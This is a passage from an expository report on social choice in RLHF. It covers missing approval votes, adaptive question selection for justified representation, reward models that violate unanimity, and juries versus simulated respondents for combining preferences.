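The second statement wins if the developer counts silence as rejection, and the first wins if the developer ignores silence. Officials often do something similar in ranked voting when they treat unranked candidates as tied for last place. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects that this practice mistakes neutrality or lack of knowledge for disapproval. The Copeland rule has a related problem, since a response that has been compared with only three others can't win more than three contests.

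Counting missing votes as disapproval can still be useful as a stress test. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) did this with 18 Polis datasets to obtain a worst-case score for methods that choose a set of statements. It also counted neutral votes, which made up 16.4% of votes cast, as disapproval. The score shows how few people a chosen set might satisfy, but it isn't a realistic estimate of opinion.

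Ignoring missing votes gives a fair estimate if chance determined who voted on what. The estimate is misleading if people skip statements they dislike, or if the platform shows a statement mainly to people who are likely to agree. A developer can try to model why votes are missing. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) did so for votes in the US Senate, where senators may be absent or choose not to vote, and ranked the votes with 2 to 7% less error than the next-best method. A simpler precaution is to record which statements each person saw, so that the developer can tell skipped statements from unseen ones.

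The most cautious approach is to consider every way of filling in the gaps. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) examines whether a chosen set of alternatives would represent voters whatever the missing votes were, or only if they were favourable. In the example above, this approach gives no definite answer, because the possible ranges of support overlap.

### Choosing what to ask next

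A developer who controls which statements people see can collect the most useful missing votes. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, study how to choose k statements that represent n people. Their basic requirement, called justified representation, is that whenever n/k or more people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of a statement on the final list. For example, if five statements are chosen for 1,000 people, any 200 people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one who approves of a chosen statement.

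Knowing how many people approve of each statement is not enough to meet this requirement. Suppose half the population approves only of statement X, the other half approves of both Y and Z, and the list has two places. The list must include X, or half the population will have no statement they approve of. But all three statements have 50% support, and the developer can identify X only by asking the same people about at least two of them. A set of 197 statements has 19,306 pairs, and longer lists can require questions about larger combinations. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, a plan that fixes all its questions in advance may need the number of participants to grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then multiply the number of participants by about 2,000.

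Their alternative uses earlier votes to decide what to show next:

1. Start with any k statements as a provisional list.
2. Show each new participant the whole list and a few other statements.
3. Score the list by giving each person 1 point for the first statement on it that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.
4. Add the statement that would raise the average score most, and remove the one whose loss would lower it least.
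5. Repeat until no other statement would add as much as 1/k of a point per person.

The stopping rule guarantees representation. If n/k people approved of a missing statement but of nothing on the list, adding that statement would give each of them a full point. The average would rise by at least 1/k, so the procedure would not have stopped. The rule also protects larger groups that agree on several statements.

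Because the developer estimates these gains from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability and can require a huge number of people. With 197 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the number required by the paper's formula could be as high as 4.3 billion. If the guarantee covers only groups twice as large, the figure falls to about 13 million.

These are worst-case figures, and the method did much better in simulations based on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants. A refined version reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often. With 20 votes per person, it passed a test of representation in 83% of runs. Choosing the most popular statements passed the same test in 62% of runs, even with access to every vote.

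To run these simulations, the researchers had to predict the votes that real participants had not cast. They warn that using predicted votes in place of real ones would probably not provide the same guarantee. The method also can't protect supporters of a statement submitted too late for enough people to see.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

Even with complete and well-chosen data, the reward model may be unable to represent the result, because it can't set each response's score independently. A linear model, for instance, scores every response by adding up features such as detail and warmth, with the same weights each time.

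When the reward model can give each response any score, RLHF always ranks a response above one that everybody likes less, because the preferred response has a higher Borda score. Economists call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can lack this property.

To illustrate the construction with round numbers, suppose two-thirds of people value detail and warmth equally, while one-third want less detail and don't care about warmth. A feature's value is 0 when a reply has an average amount of it.

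| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Brief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmer brief | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.005 |

1. Begin with the first three replies. The larger group always prefers the more detailed reply, so every pair splits people by two to one. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, about 0.47 points apart.
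2. The full and medium replies differ by one unit of detail. The medium and brief replies differ by one unit of detail and one unit of warmth. The two gaps can be equal only if warmth has no weight.
3. Now add a near-copy of each reply. The warmer brief reply is the near-copy of the brief one, and the other two have very slightly less detail than the originals. Every original comparison now appears four times in almost identical form, so the best weights hardly change.
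4. Everyone prefers the warmer brief reply to the brief one. But it has slightly less detail, and the model gives warmth almost no weight, so it gets a lower score.

More data would not help, because the calculation already uses everyone's full ranking. The proof covers Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of similar methods. It shows that such errors are possible, but not that they are common or large. In this example the two replies are almost identical, and nobody would lose much from the mistake.

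Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair will also sometimes violate unanimity. A majority label is the same whether the vote was unanimous or two to one, so it doesn't show which preferences the rule must not overrule.

Their repair, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top without overruling any unanimous preference. For first place, it considers the responses that some choice of weights could rank first under that constraint, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills each lower place in the same way, keeping the places above it fixed. A suitable ranking always exists if each person's preferences are linear, because any one person's ranking respects every unanimous preference. In the example, the rule returns the larger group's ranking, which correctly puts the warmer brief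 reply above the brief one.

The repair also follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can do so, and it ranks a response first if more than half of people like it best. But it depends on knowing exactly which preferences are unanimous, and one misclick can remove a constraint. If 1,000 people all prefer the same response but each has a 1% chance of clicking on the wrong one, the chance that nobody misclicks is about 1 in 23,000. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating unanimous preferences by sampling, and present their work as a way to compare methods rather than a replacement for RLHF.

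### Richer reward models

Unanimity can fail even when the model is more flexible than a linear one. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, if the network's parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that deeper networks have the same weakness. More flexible models need larger counterexamples, and the construction for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 responses.

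Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, rather than people, as the voters. Thousands of people will seldom all prefer the same response, but one response may well be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another. If a reward model gave that response the lower score, its ranking would contradict every principle the developer wanted it to follow.

They also found that changing the data can restore unanimity. When people disagree about a feature, large scores in either direction are heavily penalized because they are badly wrong about somebody. This limits how far the model can separate responses, so it mostly separates them on differences that are large or come up often. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally, and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart, a linear model respects every unanimous preference. This includes preferences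 between responses that were not in the training data, provided at least two voters differ.

Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail again when some directions have longer distances than others. Even under both conditions, the model can still go against a majority's preferences. A developer can equalize the distances by rescaling the data, but covering all directions may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones.

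Giving a reward model richer features can't remove contradictions between majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the model has one feature that is identical for the first and third responses, it must give them the same score. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three, but matching the majorities would then require the first response to score 0.69 points more than the second, the second 0.69 more than the third, and the third 0.69 more than the first. No set of scores can do this, and the best possible fit is no better than with one feature.

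Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from features that fail to distinguish between responses and one from preferences that no set of scores can fit. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, adding features reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But a model doesn't have to use every feature, so with unlimited data and perfect training, adding features could not raise the lowest achievable total. Fewer features probably gave better results because the data was limited or the training was imperfect.

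### Combining answers before or after training

In ordinary RLHF, the training formula determines how people's preferences are combined. Conitzer and colleagues propose two designs that let the developer openly choose the rule for combining them.

In the first design, each prompt has a jury of several people who rank the same responses. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. The developer can choose any rule that accepts rankings, but has to pay several people to judge each prompt. The reward model also can't learn how divided a jury was, because the merged ranking is the same whether it won three to two or unanimously. The developer still has to split the merged ranking into pairs and, for the reasons above, the reward model may fail to reproduce it.

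The second design combines people's preferences after training:

1. The developer trains a model to predict the rating a person would give a response, using the prompt, the response and the person's characteristics.
2. The developer draws up a large sample of characteristics that matches everyone the AI system will affect.
3. For each set of characteristics, the model predicts a rating, as if a person with those characteristics had answered.
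4. A rule combines the predicted ratings into one score, which the developer uses to train the chatbot.

One person per prompt may be enough for this design, and the developer can try a different rule without collecting new answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that simulated respondents could vote while the chatbot is in use. The chatbot would write several responses, the simulated respondents would choose among them, and the user would see the winner or a short list of winners. A related model could convert written comments, rankings and other kinds of feedback into ratings, so people could answer in whatever form they liked.

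The second design assumes that people who share the recorded characteristics also share preferences, since the model predicts the same rating for all of them. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile rate response X one point above response Y, and 40% rate Y four points above X. The group's average rating is then one point higher for Y. If the model predicts this average accurately, every simulated respondent with the profile will vote for Y, although most of the real people prefer X.

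This does no harm if the rule averages ratings, because the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. But it matters for a majority vote, or for a rule that protects the worst-off person, because those rules depend on disagreement within groups, which the model's predictions leave out. The developer could reduce the problem by predicting the whole range of ratings within each group, or by including a person's earlier answers among their characteristics.

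### How well simulated respondents match real ones

Evidence from 2026 suggests that individuals' choices are hard to predict. CoVal's scores matched individual choices less well than they matched the crowd's combined order. Models that had only the text of two responses predicted people's choices little better than chance. In PRISM-X, adapting a model to each person helped little. None of these studies tested the second design, but they suggest that characteristics such as age and country will leave much of a person's preference unexplained.

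Predictions can be much better when the model is given a person's views on the subject, as in the abortion survey for generative social choice. There, GPT-4o had each person's written views and other ratings, which is far more information than a demographic profile.

A collective choice may not need accurate predictions for each person, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out when a rule averages them. But if the model overestimates how much everyone likes flattery, the errors all point the same way, and simulating more people will not correct them. To look for such errors, a developer can keep some real people's answers out of training and check whether the simulated vote matches theirs, overall and within each group.
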